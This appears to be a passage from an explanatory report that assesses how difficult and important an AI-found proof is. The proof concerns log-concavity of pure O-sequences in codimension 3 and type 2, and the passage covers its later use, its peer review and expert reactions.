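Tsoukalas and colleagues call the argument "substantial" because it involves a nontrivial reformulation of the Hilbert function and a detailed case analysis. Neither reason is very convincing, since the reformulation was at least partly known and the five cases reduce to three short arguments. The finished proof needs no theory beyond school algebra.

A short proof can still be hard to find. In problem 846, the formula a² + ab + b² takes one line to check, but it is far from obvious to try it. The log-concavity proof has no step as surprising as that. It was difficult more because one had to see that counting and simple inequalities were enough.

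There were good reasons to doubt that these sequences would always be log-concave. The specialists' main tool, the weak Lefschetz property, does not control how fast a sequence falls. Zanello's counterexamples in neighbouring cases also made it unclear which answer to expect. Someone working on the problem in 2022 could reasonably have spent months looking for a counterexample.

The best measure of the question's difficulty would be how many capable people had tried and failed to answer it, but there is little evidence of such attempts. Zanello described several failed attempts at a related problem about general level algebras, but there is no known account like this for the log-concavity question. It had been in print for only about three and a half years, so few people may have worked on it seriously.

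Whether a problem is open is a poor guide to its difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom started their benchmark with 652 open Erdős problems, from which Bloom selected 68 for their interest and difficulty. They then gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the 68, and the other four solved none. The benchmark does not include the log-concavity question, so we can't compare its difficulty with that of the 68 problems.

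Zanello's description of the question as "perhaps the main case left open" is the nearest thing to an expert rating of its importance. Tsoukalas and colleagues repeat this as "the principal remaining open case", without the "perhaps". Both phrases refer to a classification by number of variables and number of monomials, in which the theorem fills one important gap. The result would probably make a respectable short paper in a specialist journal, like the one that published Zanello's question.

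### Has anyone used it?

No paper since May 2026 is known to extend or apply the theorem. Half a year is a short time in pure mathematics, so this is only weak evidence that the theorem will remain unused.

Researchers built on another result from the same project much sooner. The agent proved a better bound on how quickly a certain optimization algorithm converges, and the team released that proof as a separate preprint in April 2026. When the main paper came out in May, Tsoukalas and colleagues could already cite work by Cai and Zheng that extended the result.

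A specialist in commutative algebra who follows new papers in that field could easily miss the log-concavity theorem, because it has a paragraph in the main text and a proof in the supplement of a paper filed under artificial intelligence. The optimization result has its own paper, and the team has announced others on graph theory, quantum optics and the problem from Green's list.

The theorem's narrow scope is a more lasting limitation. Mathematicians often use results of this kind to rule out candidate sequences. For example, *Existence of Kähler algebras with Chow polynomials as Hilbert series* (2026), a January paper on algebras with special symmetry properties, gives a complete test for pure O-sequences of socle degree 2. The sequence (1, h₁, h₂) is a pure O-sequence exactly when h₁/2 ≤ h₂ ≤ h₁(h₁ + 1)/2. No complete test is available for longer sequences, so the paper uses Hibi's inequalities,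 which hold for any number of variables and monomials. The log-concavity theorem cannot be used as generally because it applies only in codimension 3 and type 2.

Even in codimension 3 and type 2, the theorem is rarely needed to rule out a particular list, because a computer can check every pair of monomials that could produce it. It is more likely to be useful in an argument that has to cover every degree at once, or as a starting point for the open cases of three monomials and of general level algebras.

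### Peer review and expert opinion

*Science* published the peer-reviewed version of the study on October 8, 2026. An article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (张, 2026), reports the same main figures as the May paper. It mentions algebraic geometry only in a list of fields where the system has worked on research problems. No change to the account of the log-concavity theorem is known.

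According to 张, a commentary in the same issue of *Science* concludes that the era of AI for research-level mathematics has arrived. The article also mentions that some mathematicians worry that heavy use of AI could weaken people's motivation to explore problems and understand proofs. Both points concern AI in mathematics generally, not how much this theorem matters to people who study Hilbert functions.

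The same is true of most of the reaction in Germany. The Science Media Center asked Schmitt, Andreas Thom and Thomas Nikolaus about the system and about AI in mathematics generally. According to the Center's summary, the experts see clear progress but think existing systems cannot replace people, and they advise researchers to consider data protection. That advice follows a dispute in which mathematicians feared that their conversations with AI systems had contributed to the companies' proofs. The companies denied this.

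Schmitt, who says he is not an expert in the relevant areas, gives the most direct assessment of the study's results. He calls the work an interesting data point for May 2026 but considers its results much less relevant than the proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year. Adamczewski and Bloom give examples of competing results. On May 20, around the time the AlphaProof Nexus paper appeared, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when polynomial maps can be reversed, and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. Zanello's question, by contrast, was known mainly to a small group of specialists.

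Schmitt praises the team for publishing both Lean proofs and human-written versions in ordinary mathematical language, but notes that outsiders cannot use AlphaProof Nexus. He disagrees with mathematicians who object to AI companies using open problems as a testing ground, because he considers these problems common property that nobody should reserve. He thinks current systems are still weak at developing good mathematical ideas, opening new lines of research and writing up results clearly.

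Schmitt has worked with Gergely Bérczi, a coauthor of the study. Aarhus University reports that Bérczi helped develop ProofCouncil, another AI system for mathematics, as part of a project that Schmitt leads. If anything, this connection makes Schmitt's cool assessment of the results more notable. Bérczi, as a coauthor, could not independently review the log-concavity result.

Zanello, Iarrobino, Migliore and Uwe Nagel, another coauthor of the memoir, are not known to have commented publicly on the proof. They could best judge whether serious attempts at the descent had failed and whether the second-difference argument might help with three monomials.
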